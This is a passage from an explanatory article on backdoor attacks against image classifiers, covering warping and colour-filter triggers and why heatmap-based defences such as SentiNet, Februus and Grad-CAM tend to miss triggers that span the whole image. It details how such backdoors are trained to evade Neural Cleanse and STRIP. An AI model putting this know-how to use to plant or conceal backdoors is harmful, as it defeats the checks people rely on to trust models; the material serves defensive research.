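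How much of an image a trigger covers does not determine how visible it is, as the two blended triggers show most clearly. Both cover the whole image at the same ratio of 0.2, but Chen and colleagues could plainly see Hello Kitty as a watermark across the face, while the noise was hard to notice. The corner square is localized and very faint, yet Li and colleagues describe it as still quite obvious against a dark background. Researchers also disagree about how visible smooth triggers are. Zeng and colleagues regard theirs as stealthy and multiply it by five so that readers can see it in print, whereas *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021), which proposes its own frequency-based attack, calls smooth triggers of this kind visible.

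A trigger that people can't see may still be easy for software to find. The frequency detector caught almost all of the invisible noise but missed nearly a tenth of the plain white squares in CIFAR10. SentiNet, Februus and NEO don't rely on human eyesight either, so a low-contrast trigger isn't necessarily a problem for them, as NEO's results with half-transparent triggers showed. Coverage matters more than contrast, because a trigger that spans the whole image leaves these defenses no region to single out.

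Triggers that vary between images cause a further problem for the transplant tests in SentiNet and NEO. A blended or smooth trigger uses the same pattern in every image, so in principle a large enough piece of it could work on another image. With ISSBA on ImageNet, however, even the complete residual from one image activates the backdoor in another only 23.3% of the time.

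## How do warping and colour-filter triggers work without adding a pattern?

An attacker can use a change to the picture's own pixels as the trigger, instead of adding something new such as a blended cartoon, a hidden message or a smooth ripple. A warp shifts the pixels slightly, as if the picture were printed on a rubber sheet and stretched. A colour filter leaves every pixel in place but gives it a new colour that depends on its old one. Abbasi and colleagues put geometric warps and similar changes in a separate category, transformation-based triggers. SentiNet, Februus and NEO look for an object placed in the scene, and these triggers don't add one.

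### Bending the picture

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, started from the idea that people are good at spotting things that don't belong in a picture but bad at noticing small changes of shape. Their trigger is a displacement field $M$, which assigns a short arrow to every position $p$ in the frame. To fill in position $p$ of the triggered picture $x'$, the software follows the arrow and copies whatever the original picture $x$ has at the other end:

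$$x'(p) = x(p + M(p))$$

The attacker makes the warping field once and uses it for every picture. The attacker lays a coarse grid over the frame (4 × 4 in the main experiments), draws a random arrow at each grid point, and scales the arrows to a chosen average length. Bicubic interpolation, a standard way of enlarging images smoothly, then fills in the arrows for all the other pixels. In a 32 × 32 picture, 16 random arrows determine all 1,024, so neighbouring pixels move almost together and the picture bends gently instead of breaking up. Finally, the attacker shortens any arrow that points outside the frame, because it would leave a suspicious blank margin.

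Most arrows end between pixels, so the software takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, which is called bilinear interpolation. The brightness of each pixel in the warped picture therefore stays within the range of the original pixels used to compute it.

Nguyen and Tran decided against simpler transformations, such as a rotation or a change of perspective, because these happen whenever a camera moves. A picture triggered that way could be identical to a clean photograph of the same scene from another angle. A random bend also looks natural, but ordinary photographs are unlikely to contain the same one.

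### Why the residual follows outlines

The formula for the warp shows which pixels change. Suppose the arrow at $p$ points $M_1$ pixels to the right and $M_2$ pixels down. If the arrow is short, the brightness at its far end is roughly the brightness at $p$ plus the length of the step times the slope. This is the first-order Taylor approximation:

$$x(p + M(p)) \approx x(p) + M(p)\cdot\nabla x(p)$$

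Here $\nabla x(p)$ is the image gradient, the pair of slopes that describe how fast brightness changes to the right and downwards. (Grad-CAM uses a different gradient, that of the class score.) Subtracting the clean picture leaves the residual:

$$x'(p) - x(p) \approx M_1\frac{\partial x}{\partial p_1} + M_2\frac{\partial x}{\partial p_2}$$

Where brightness is constant, both slopes are zero, so the pixel stays the same however long the arrow is. An arrow along an edge also changes nothing, because brightness is the same at both ends. The residual is largest where an arrow crosses a sharp edge.

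Take a row of eight pixels with a dark background on the left, a short stretch of gradual shading, and a bright road sign on the right. Suppose every arrow points 0.2 pixels to the right. Each new value is then 80% of the pixel's own brightness plus 20% of its right-hand neighbour's:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
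| After | 50 | 50 | 52 | 62 | 96 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Residual | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The warp applies to the whole row, but the background and the face of the sign are unchanged. The gradual shading changes by 2, and the pixel at the edge of the sign changes by 26, which is 0.2 times the jump of 130 between pixels 5 and 6. The approximation is exact here because linear interpolation uses a constant slope between neighbouring pixels. In a real picture it is least accurate at sharp edges and with longer arrows, but it still shows where the picture changes.

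The residual of a warp therefore looks something like a faint outline drawing of the picture. Unlike a blended trigger's residual, it has no part that is the same in every picture. The field of arrows is fixed, but its effect is visible only where the picture has an edge or some texture. If an attacker warps a photograph of a dog and one of a bridge with the same field, one residual will look like a dog and the other like a bridge. The residual is sample-specific, as ISSBA's is, even though the rule that produces it never changes.

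The pixels that change most lie along the outline of the object, which the classifier needs to recognise it. This is a problem for a defence that cuts out a region, because a box around the strongest part of the residual would often enclose the object itself.

### Teaching the network the right warp

Nguyen and Tran assume that the attacker controls all of training and delivers the finished model. They first trained networks on a mixture of clean images and warped images with the target label. These networks had high clean accuracy and attack success, but they hadn't learned to recognise the warping itself.

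Neural Cleanse, a defence that inspects a model before use, searches for the smallest pattern that turns any picture into a given class. It repeats this for each class, and if one needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the model probably has a backdoor. For a clean CIFAR-10 network, the pattern for the airplane class was large and shaped like an airplane. For the network trained on warped pictures, it was a few scattered points. Nguyen and Tran concluded that the network had learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping process instead of the warp itself. They don't identify the artefacts, but interpolation is a likely source. It averages neighbouring pixels, which blurs the picture slightly, and a network might detect this blur more easily than the warp.

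They then added a "noise mode". In the main experiments, each training picture had a 10% chance of receiving the attacker's warp and the target label. It had a 20% chance of receiving a different warp, made by adding random offsets to the attacker's field, while keeping its correct label. The remaining 70% stayed clean. Because the differently warped pictures also go through interpolation, interpolation artefacts no longer predict the target class, and the network has to learn the attacker's particular field. After this change, the pattern that Neural Cleanse recovered for the target class looked much like the one from a clean network, and the method no longer flagged the network as backdoored.

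| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Accuracy under other warps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.52% | 99.86% | 98.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.15% | 99.55% | 93.55% |
| GTSRB (German signs) | 98.97% | 98.78% | 98.01% |
| CelebA (faces) | 78.99% | 99.33% | 76.74% |

CelebA has the lowest clean accuracy, probably because its eight classes are combinations of heavy makeup, an open mouth and a smile, which are hard to tell apart in small pictures. (Nguyen and Tran give this figure as 79.77% in their text.) The last column shows that the networks respond to one particular bend and mostly ignore others. Attack success also varied little with the choice of field, averaging 99.40% across eight random fields on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points.

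In a variant of the attack, the backdoor moves each picture to the class after its true one instead of to a single target. Attack success was then 93.36% on CIFAR-10 and 78.58% on CelebA, both just below clean accuracy, as expected, since the network must identify the true class before it can output the next one. A warped picture therefore still contains almost all the information needed to recognise the object, so a defender may be able to recover the correct label.

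Nguyen and Tran also showed 50 clean and 50 warped pictures on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The network classified 98% of the clean ones correctly, and the attack succeeded on 96% of the warped ones. The test was small, and the attacker has to put a whole warped picture in front of the camera, but the warp evidently still works after being photographed from a screen.

### Can people see the warp?

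To test whether people could see the trigger, Nguyen and Tran made a triggered copy of each of 25 German traffic sign images and mixed the copies with the originals. Forty people who had learned how the attack worked then judged whether each of the 50 images was genuine. Nguyen and Tran repeated the test with four other triggers, including a patch and a blended image.

| Trigger | Triggered pictures misjudged | Clean pictures misjudged | All pictures misjudged |
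|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blended image | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

The warp was clearly harder to spot than the others, but the word "imperceptible" in the paper's title is too strong. Random guessing would have been wrong half the time, but participants identified 61.4% of the warped signs and wrongly suspected only 17.4% of the clean ones. The set included both the clean and warped versions of each sign, which may have made the task easier than it would be in practice.

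People most often noticed the warp in two traffic signs, a round one that was not quite round and one with a slightly curved right edge. Both distortions are consistent with the approximation above. The warp is probably harder to hide in traffic signs because their outlines are simple and familiar. A bend of the same size would be much harder to notice in a tree or a cloud.

### Instagram filters as triggers

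A colour filter changes what a pixel looks like and leaves its position alone. In its simplest form, it is a single function $T$ that takes a colour and returns a colour, applied at every position:

$$x'(p) = T(x(p))$$

Liu, Lee and colleagues (*ABS*, 2019) used two Instagram filters as triggers to test a scanner for backdoored models. The Nashville filter makes a picture yellowish and increases its contrast. The Gotham filter makes it almost black and white, with high contrast and a bluish tint. Both filters are plainly visible, but many people apply them to their own photographs, so a filtered picture needn't look suspicious.

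Liu and colleagues call these "feature space" attacks because the change to the pixels differs from one picture to the next. A fixed rule can produce this variation. For example, a contrast function might move every brightness 20% further from the middle value of 128. A pixel of 100 then becomes about 94, while a pixel of 200 becomes about 214. The same rule darkens one pixel and lightens the other, so the residual depends on the picture.

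Networks learned the filters about as easily as they learned stickers:

| Dataset | Networks tested | Attack success, Nashville | Attack success, Gotham |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 99.7–100% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 3 | 98.7–99.7% | 99.3–99.8% |
| ImageNet (top five predictions) | 1 | 93.8% | 98.3% |

For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, each result is an average over three models, with 1%, 9% and 50% of the training data poisoned. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy never fell by as much as one point, which supports Liu and colleagues' claim that such attacks do not degrade the accuracy of the original model. On GTSRB, however, it fell by 4.6 points for one network with the Nashville filter and by 4.2 points with Gotham.

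Neural Cleanse looks for a patch, but a filter trigger is a function applied to the whole picture. In the same experiments, even with the full training set available, it identified between 17% and 33% of the filter backdoors, depending on the network, compared with 60% to 78% of those with pixel triggers. ABS searches for the filter directly by fitting a simple one-layer transformation of the picture. On average, the transformations it recovered made the network assign at least 90% of held-out test pictures to the target class. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ABS might not be able to recover a more complicated filter.

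Instagram filters later became a standard test case in TrojAI, a backdoor-detection research programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. NIST, the US standards institute, lists two kinds of trigger for the August 2020 models: a polygon pasted onto a traffic sign, and one of five filters (Gotham, Nashville, Kelvin, Lomo or Toaster) applied to the whole picture. NIST trained the December 2020 models on invented traffic signs placed over photographs of roads, and half of the models had a backdoor. *TAD* (2021), which proposes a detector for such models, explains that a polygon replaces the pixels of one region, while a filter changes the colour of every pixel.

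In TrojAI's source code, the Gotham filter raises the brightness by a fifth, cuts the colour saturation to a tenth, tints the picture dark blue, adjusts the mid-tones and increases the contrast twice. Each step depends on a pixel's colour but not its position. The code also has a helper that multiplies a centred layer over the picture. If the layer varies from the middle to the edges, as in an old photograph with dark corners, the result also depends on position and the formula above is only an approximation.

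### One shift for every pixel

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Color Backdoor*, use an even simpler function. It adds the same three numbers, $t = (t_1, t_2, t_3)$, to the three colour values of every pixel:

$$T(c) = c + t$$

Suppose the shift is +12 for red, −4 for green and +8 for blue. A grey road pixel at (100, 100, 100) becomes (112, 96, 108), a slightly purple grey. A nearly white cloud pixel at (250, 250, 250) would become (262, 246, 258), but values stop at 255, so it becomes (255, 246, 255).

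Apart from such capped values, the residual is the same at every pixel, so a uniform shift in red, green and blue is equivalent to adding a pattern of one solid colour. The shift changes only the flat first wave in each colour channel and should leave almost none of the high-frequency traces that the detector of Zeng and colleagues relies on. Jiang and colleagues report their main results in a different colour system, LUV, which separates lightness from colour. Because the conversion between the two systems is not linear, a constant shift in LUV changes the red, green and blue values of different colours by different amounts.

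They poisoned 5% of the training data and searched for a shift that was easy to learn while keeping the pictures natural:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no backdoor | Clean accuracy, colour shift | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.05% | 89.77% | 97.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.86% | 65.86% | 96.27% |
| GTSRB | 93.33% | 93.36% | 99.70% |
| ImageNet | 71.67% | 69.11% | 98.16% |

The search helped but wasn't essential, since shifts chosen at random still succeeded between 83.54% and 92.02% of the time. The choice of colour system didn't matter much either. *Appendix for Color Backdoor* (2023) reports success rates above 90% in almost every combination of six systems and four datasets, with a low of 82.95%.

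The network has to detect a colour filter without the original picture for comparison. One slightly purple road pixel is not enough evidence, because some roads are slightly purple. The network presumably combines weak evidence from many pixels and detects that the overall mix of colours is unusual. Some clean photographs will have a similar mix by chance, which may partly explain why clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by 2.56 points.

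People have the same difficulty without the original for comparison, and they tend to recognise objects more by shape than by colour. A small colour shift could easily pass for a different camera setting or time of day. However, Jiang and colleagues use similarity scores and examples to support their claim that the pictures look natural and, unlike Nguyen and Tran, didn't run a test with human viewers.

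An attacker can also apply colour triggers physically, without access to the image file. This weakens Chen and colleagues' objection to blending, that an attacker can't alter the whole image when it comes from someone else's camera. According to the *Appendix for Color Backdoor*, shining a phone's torch on an object activated a backdoor in an ImageNet model more than 98% of the time. A torch lights a scene unevenly, so the colour shift isn't exactly uniform. *Kaleidoscope* (2023), which uses red, green and blue filters as triggers, reports physical-world success rates above 84% under different lighting and camera angles.

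### What a crop keeps

A colour filter shifts every pixel in a picture, so any crop also contains the shift. The network may still recognise the tint if the crop is large enough to contain a fair mix of colours. The same is true of what remains after a defender covers one region.

A warping trigger depends on a pattern of pixel shifts across the whole image. A crop contains only the shifts from its own region, so pasting it elsewhere puts them where the trigger has different shifts. Training with the noise mode also keeps the network from responding to warps that merely resemble the right one.

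Jiang and colleagues tested something close to this. They shrank each picture by two pixels and padded it with black to restore its size, which moves most of the content slightly but hardly changes its colours. Their comparison includes an Instagram-style filter:

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, before shrinking | 96.14% | 97.09% | 89.86% |
| WaNet, after shrinking | 57.13% | 15.77% | 99.06% |
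| Filter, before shrinking | 99.14% | 98.83% | 99.17% |
| Filter, after shrinking | 92.57% | 90.07% | 98.13% |
| Colour shift, before shrinking | 97.55% | 96.27% | 99.70% |
| Colour shift, after shrinking | 93.61% | 92.15% | 99.29% |

When images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were shrunk, the two colour triggers lost less than nine points of attack success, while WaNet lost 39 and 81. This is consistent with a warp depending on position and a colour change not depending on it. Shrinking also blurs fine detail, though, so part of WaNet's loss may have nothing to do with position. On the German signs, WaNet became more successful after shrinking, which doesn't fit the position explanation. Jiang and colleagues don't discuss this result, but it is a reason not to assume that moving the picture slightly will always disable a warp.

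Neither warping nor colour-filter triggers seem to survive being blended with another picture. STRIP, a detection method from 2019, blends each incoming picture with several clean ones and raises an alarm if the predicted class stays the same, as it usually does when the picture has a strong sticker on it. Nguyen and Tran found that blending breaks the warp because the second picture adds unwarped outlines, and Jiang and colleagues found that it also destroys the colour shift. In both cases, blending disabled the backdoor, so the predictions varied about as much as they do for clean pictures and STRIP missed the attack.

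## What does Grad-CAM show when the trigger covers the whole image?

SentiNet and Februus both treat the hottest part of a Grad-CAM heatmap as the possible location of a trigger. This is usually right when the trigger is a sticker. *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compares a triggered image's maps for its true class and the target class, and the target-class map highlights the trigger. A blend, warp or colour filter has no such location, but the map still has a hottest part. For many common networks, simple arithmetic suggests where that part will be, and the published heatmaps partly agree.

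### Splitting a score by position

Many classifiers, including the widely used ResNets, end in the same two steps. Global average pooling replaces each feature map $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer with its average over all $Z$ positions. A linear layer then multiplies each average by a weight $w_k^c$, adds the results and adds a constant $b^c$ for the class:

$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^k\Big) + b^c$$

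Because these steps only add numbers and multiply them by fixed weights, the two sums can change places. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this to give every position its own score for the class:

$$y^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^c + b^c, \qquad M_{ij}^c = \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

They call $M^c$ the class activation map. The class score is the average of this map plus a constant. (Zhou and colleagues write a sum instead of an average and set the constant to zero, because it had little or no effect on accuracy. *CNN Attention Guidance for Improved Orthopedics Radiographic Fracture Classification* (2022), which uses the maps on X-rays, keeps it.)

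For such a network, Grad-CAM produces the same map, as Selvaraju and colleagues prove in an appendix. Raising $A^k$ by 1 at any position raises the class score by $w_k^c/Z$, so the gradient is the same everywhere, and its average, which Grad-CAM uses as the weight for the feature map, is also $w_k^c/Z$. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is therefore $M^c/Z$. Each cell equals its position's contribution to the class score, and the cells add up to that score, apart from the constant.

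### A picture of 16 cells

Suppose the last layer has a 4 × 4 grid because the network has halved the width and height of a 32 × 32 picture three times. The true class scores 6. The target class would score 0 on the clean picture, but the trigger adds 10, so the network outputs the target class. Assume that the constants are zero and that removing a cell removes only that cell's contributions to the two class scores.

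A sticker might put all of its evidence for the target class in one cell. The score is an average over 16 cells, so a target score of 10 requires a value of 160 in that cell, and removing the cell cuts the score to 0. If the true class has 6 in every cell, its score only falls from 6 to about 5.6, so the network gives the right answer again.

A full-image trigger might instead put 10 in every cell. If the evidence for the true class is also spread evenly, removing a share $r$ of the picture leaves $10(1-r)$ for the target class and $6(1-r)$ for the true class. The target class's lead shrinks from 4 to $4(1-r)$, so the network becomes less confident, but the label stays the same as long as any of the picture remains.

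Real objects rarely fill the frame so evenly. Suppose the object occupies four cells with 24 in each, which again averages to 6 across the whole grid. A defence that removes those four cells leaves 7.5 for the target class and 0 for the true class, which is worse than leaving the image unchanged.

| Trigger evidence | True-class evidence | Cells removed | Target score after | True-class score after |
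|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 in one cell | 6 in every cell | The trigger's cell | 0 | 5.6 |
| 10 in every cell | 6 in every cell | Any 4 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 in every cell | 6 in every cell | Any 12 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 in every cell | 24 in each of 4 cells | Those 4 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 10 in every cell | 24 in each of 4 cells | 7 of the other 12 | 5.6 | 6 |

Only the removal in the last row works against the even trigger. It keeps the object and removes background, which carries trigger evidence but nothing useful. To do this, a defender would need to know where the object is and discard almost half of the image.

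Repainting changes the calculation slightly. If an inpainting network could restore the true-class evidence perfectly without restoring the trigger, the target class would have $10(1-r)$ against the true class's full 6, and the true class would win once $r$ exceeded 0.4. But Februus already had trouble repainting much smaller areas.

### Why the threshold picks the object

The defences remove the hottest cells of the target-class map, so their effect depends on which cells are hottest. The clean picture already has a map for the target class, even though that class scores 0. Suppose the picture shows a dog, the target class is "cat", and the four cells that contain the dog look slightly like a cat. Those four cells might each have a value of 3, and the twelve background cells a value of −1, which averages to 0.

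An even trigger adds 10 to every cell, so the dog's cells rise to 13 and the background to 9. The score rises from 0 to 10, but the order of the cells stays the same, so a threshold that keeps only the highest cells will still select the dog.

The effect is even stronger if the software rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, as many programs do before displaying it. Rescaling turns the triggered picture's values of 13 and 9 into 1 and 0. On the clean picture, the ReLU first turns 3 and −1 into 3 and 0, which rescaling also turns into 1 and 0. The two heatmaps are identical, although the trigger makes the network misclassify one of the pictures.

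SentiNet's rule keeps every cell above 15% of the peak. If the map isn't stretched and the peak is 13, the cutoff is 1.95 and all 16 cells pass. The same trigger can therefore produce a mask around the object or around the whole picture, depending on how the software scales the map.

The example assumes that the object is already the brightest part of the target-class map. This is plausible because feature maps tend to respond more strongly to a textured object than to plain background. Zhou and colleagues show maps of one photograph for each of the network's top five classes. The maps for "dome" and "palace" both fall on the building, but the first highlights its upper, round part and the second its lower, flat part. A map for an unrelated target class might be less orderly.

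A warp should make the object stand out even more, because its residual is strongest along sharp outlines. In the example, it might add 20 to the dog's cells and less than 7 to the others.

### Where the model is too simple

Zhou and colleagues point out that average pooling rewards a network for finding every informative part of an object, whereas max pooling, which keeps only the highest value of each feature map, rewards finding just one. The same reasoning suggests that a network with average pooling will use a trigger everywhere it appears.

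A trigger that changes every pixel need not supply equal evidence everywhere. Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022) found in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* that ISSBA left only 9.25% of pixel values unchanged in images of German traffic signs and 7.83% in images of faces, so its residual covers nearly the whole image. But the changes varied in size. On the signs, about 17% of the values changed by 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, while 39% changed by 5 or more. The network may also detect the hidden string more easily in some places than in others.

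The sum over positions is exact only for the last layer. The earlier layers are non-linear, so removing half of a trigger from the picture needn't remove half of its effect. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) studies pretrained vision encoders (networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other models to use) by covering more and more of a triggered picture. Both patch and blended triggers stop working once almost half of the trigger is covered. In the 16-cell example, by contrast, removing half of the cells would leave the target class ahead by 5 to 3. Recognising a trigger seems to depend partly on a threshold, below which there is too little evidence of the trigger for it to have any effect.

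The cells in a Grad-CAM map aren't independent, because each one responds to an area of the picture much larger than its own square. In a deep network, this area can extend across most of the frame. Covering one part of the picture therefore changes the values of cells around it, and the network may detect the edge of the cover as a new feature. A hot cell shows where the last convolutional layer registered the evidence, but the pixels responsible may lie some distance away.

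The coarse grid makes the location less certain still, though smooth colours in an enlarged heatmap can make it look much more precise than it is. Zhou and colleagues found that GoogLeNet's 7 × 7 grid was too coarse for accurate bounding boxes. Removing some of the network's layers to obtain a 14 × 14 grid reduced the localization error for the top prediction from 60.09% to 56.40%, even though the classification error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%.

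Finally, some networks don't end in global average pooling and a single linear layer. The original VGG-16 has several fully connected layers after its last feature maps, and so does the network that Nguyen and Tran used for handwritten digits. In these networks the gradient varies with position, and Grad-CAM discards this variation by averaging the gradient, so the cells of its map don't necessarily add up to the score. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes another map for this reason.

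### Diffuse, clean-looking and misplaced maps

A heatmap can fail to locate a full-image trigger in three ways, and they cause different problems for a defender.

| Map | What it looks like | What a defence would cut out |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | Warm almost everywhere | Most of the picture |
| Clean-looking | Hot on the object, as for an untouched picture | The object |
| Misplaced | A compact hot spot away from the object | A piece of background with a little of the trigger |

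A diffuse map is perhaps the least misleading, because a defender can see that it highlights no particular region. A map that looks like one from a clean image gives no sign of the trigger. A map with a misplaced hot spot might convince a person that the image contains a sticker, especially if the hot spot appears in the same position in many images.

Backdoor researchers usually score a heatmap by how much of it falls on the trigger. *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway* (2026) does this for models that list the objects in a picture and the relations between them. Over 1,000 pictures, the share of attention inside a localized trigger's region rose from 0.17% in a clean model to 7.7% in a backdoored one, a clear increase for a small region. But if the trigger covers the whole picture, the share is always 100% for both clean and backdoored models.

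Other measurements are more useful for a full-image trigger. A map's spread can show whether it is diffuse, its distance from the clean picture's map can show whether the two look alike, and the peak's position across many pictures can show whether there is a fixed hot spot. Few papers report any of these measurements, and most of the evidence is example heatmaps that the researchers judged by eye.

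### Published maps of convolutional networks

Nguyen and Tran give the clearest report of a clean-looking map. They computed Grad-CAM for the highest-scoring class, as a defence would. This is the correct class for a clean model and the target class for a backdoored model given a warped picture. They found that the heatmaps "look like the ones from any clean model" and attributed this to the warp acting on the entire image. The same result follows from the 16-cell example, provided that the object is the brightest part of the target-class map. But Nguyen and Tran report no measure of similarity and don't say how many pictures they examined.

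Li and colleagues used ResNet-18 to compare ISSBA with two localized triggers, an opaque corner square and a faint one, on their ImageNet subset and on celebrity faces. Grad-CAM located both squares but not ISSBA's trigger. Low contrast alone can't explain this failure, because the faint square altered the picture far less than ISSBA did by their measure of similarity. Grad-CAM also failed when they repeated the ISSBA maps with VGG-16, which doesn't normally have the pooling needed for the exact sum. Grad-CAM's maps for ISSBA also differed significantly from one triggered picture to the next, which suggests that ISSBA doesn't produce one fixed hot spot.

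Li and colleagues identify two conditions for defences based on saliency maps. The trigger must be compact and large enough to appear in the map, and it must be the same in every image, because a defender confirms a suspicious region by finding it repeatedly. ISSBA breaks both conditions, so their experiment doesn't separate the effects of covering the whole image and varying between images. A fixed full-image blend would help separate them, but their main comparison doesn't include one.

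Li and colleagues come closer to such a comparison in their supplementary tests. They adapted a trigger, which they describe as a universal adversarial perturbation, from an attack on video classifiers, and report that Grad-CAM "stably identified" it. Such perturbations often cover the whole image, but they don't state how much of it this one covered, so it may have been another localized trigger. If it did cover the whole image, then a fixed full-image pattern can produce a steady hot spot, contrary to the assumption that its evidence is spread evenly across the image.

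*FIBA* (2021), which attacks models for medical images, contradicts Nguyen and Tran more directly. It reports that Grad-CAM identifies the anomalous trigger regions of BadNets, a blended trigger and WaNet. WaNet warps the whole image and so has no trigger region, so this presumably means that the heatmap highlighted an unusual area. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021) also reports unusual regions in the heatmaps of earlier attacks.

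The disagreement about WaNet may come from differences in the images or the training. A medical scan has different outlines from a photograph of a car, so a warp would leave traces in different places. A network trained without WaNet's noise mode might also respond to interpolation artefacts, which needn't be strongest on the object. The disagreement may also be partly about definitions, because a map can differ visibly from the clean one without showing where the trigger is. Either way, warping triggers are not guaranteed to produce a clean-looking map.

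*FIBA*'s trigger mixes a second picture's amplitude spectrum into the original's, which changes the strength of the original's waves. The backdoored model's heatmap resembled the clean model's, with no unusual activity in any region. This is the closest published counterpart to the low-frequency triggers described earlier, and it fits the idea that changing a wave spreads the evidence across the whole image. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a toolkit for comparing attacks and defences, includes a map of how much each frequency contributes to a prediction, which seems better suited to these triggers.

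Several other papers report clean-looking maps, but they say less about the effect of coverage:

- *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM highlights the same area in a clean model and in one with its Grond backdoor. Grond is also designed to be hard to detect in the model's weights, so the trigger's coverage may not be the only reason.
- *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) found little difference between clean and triggered heatmaps on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. It attributes this to the subtlety of the trigger.
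- *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) shows similar clean and triggered maps on four datasets, but computes them for the true class. Even with a sticker, the true-class and target-class maps of a backdoored network can differ, so these maps don't show what a defence would see when it uses the predicted class.

Colour filters seem to be missing from this literature, so the following predictions appear to be untested. The 16-cell example suggests that a uniform colour shift would produce a diffuse map before stretching and a clean-looking one afterwards, because every position changes by roughly the same amount. A filter that raises contrast should leave more evidence in the brightest and darkest areas.

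### Attention in vision transformers

Vision transformers split the image into square patches instead of using convolutional feature maps. Each patch is updated with information from the others, weighted by attention. An extra token, called CLS, collects a summary of the whole image, which the classifier usually uses to make its prediction. The CLS token's attention weights over the patches form a map of where the network takes information from, but this map doesn't show how much each patch adds to a particular class score.

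Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own map. In *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how triggers affect these heads. On clean pictures, different heads attend to different places but concentrate their attention to a similar degree. A conspicuous patch trigger draws nearly all of them to the same small region. When a faint pattern is blended over the whole picture, some heads attend to almost every patch, while others concentrate on the few patches where the trigger is most prominent.

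Huang and colleagues measure the concentration of a head by its entropy. If $a_i$ is the share of attention that goes to patch $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i a_i \log a_i$$

With 16 patches, a head that spreads its attention evenly has an entropy of $\log 16 \approx 2.77$, and a head that attends to only one patch has an entropy of 0. The entropies of two heads of each kind would have a variance of about 1.92. Four heads that each spread their attention evenly over four patches would all have an entropy of 1.39, so the variance would be 0 even if they attended to different patches. Huang and colleagues compute this variance in every layer and use the highest value as a sign of a blended trigger.

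Their result makes it harder to separate diffuse maps from misplaced ones, because one image can produce both at once. Averaging the heads into a single heatmap would hide this. The narrow heads would create hot spots on an even background, and a defence that removed the hot spots would leave most of the trigger in place. The evidence for blended triggers is limited, since three of the four attacks in their experiments use patches. The fourth targets the vision encoder of LLaVA, a model that captions images and answers questions about them.

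In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) backdoored a vision transformer with WaNet, a warping trigger, and, separately, with a sticker the size of one 16 × 16 patch. They measured the distance between the attention maps of clean and triggered pictures, where 0 means identical. They also tested a defence that puts a black patch over the location with the most attention, which shows whether covering that location disables the trigger.

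| | ImageNet, 10 classes | ImageNet, all classes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map distance, sticker | 3.25 | 2.69 | 0.62 | 10.93 |
| Map distance, WaNet | 2.04 | 1.28 | 2.05 | 1.51 |
| Attack success, sticker | 99.80% | 99.93% | 99.67% | 97.77% |
| Same, hottest spot covered | 11.80% | 3.01% | 33.62% | 1.58% |
| Attack success, WaNet | 92.40% | 96.65% | 99.82% | 99.33% |
| Same, hottest spot covered | 78.40% | 88.75% | 14.50% | 1.56% |

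The warp changed the attention map less than the sticker did on three of the four datasets, all but CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the sticker barely changed the map, yet covering the map's hottest spot still cut the sticker's success by about two thirds. A small change in the map can evidently be enough to put the peak on the trigger, so the size of the change is a limited guide to whether the map locates the trigger.

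The two ImageNet columns agree well with the 16-cell example. Covering the hottest spot stopped most sticker attacks but had little effect on the warp. Liu and colleagues also deleted random patches from the pictures in the ten-class set. This reduced the WaNet model's ability to recognise objects far more than it weakened the attack. Clean accuracy fell from 92.80% to 71.00%, while attack success fell only from 92.40% to 92.20%. For the sticker, attack success fell from 99.80% to 58.20%, presumably because some deletions hit the sticker.

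On the CIFAR datasets, covering one spot stopped most or nearly all of the warping attacks. A trigger with evidence spread evenly across the image should have survived this, and Liu and colleagues don't explain why it didn't. The warp changed these pictures much less, with a total pixel difference of 5.5 on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on CIFAR-100, compared with 39.2 and 31.6 on the two ImageNet sets. The backdoor may therefore have had barely enough evidence to work, so that losing one patch, or the disturbance from a black square, was enough to stop it.

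## What happens when the three defences meet these triggers?

Full-image triggers seem to get past all three defences, though at different points. Measured detection rates support this for SentiNet, while the case for Februus and NEO rests mainly on how they work. A heatmap that misses the trigger isn't enough to show that a defence fails, because SentiNet tests the region it finds before raising an alarm, Februus repaints whatever it cuts out, and NEO doesn't use a heatmap. Any of these might make up for a poor location.

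### SentiNet pastes the wrong evidence

The result of SentiNet's transplant test depends on what the pasted region contains and how large it is.

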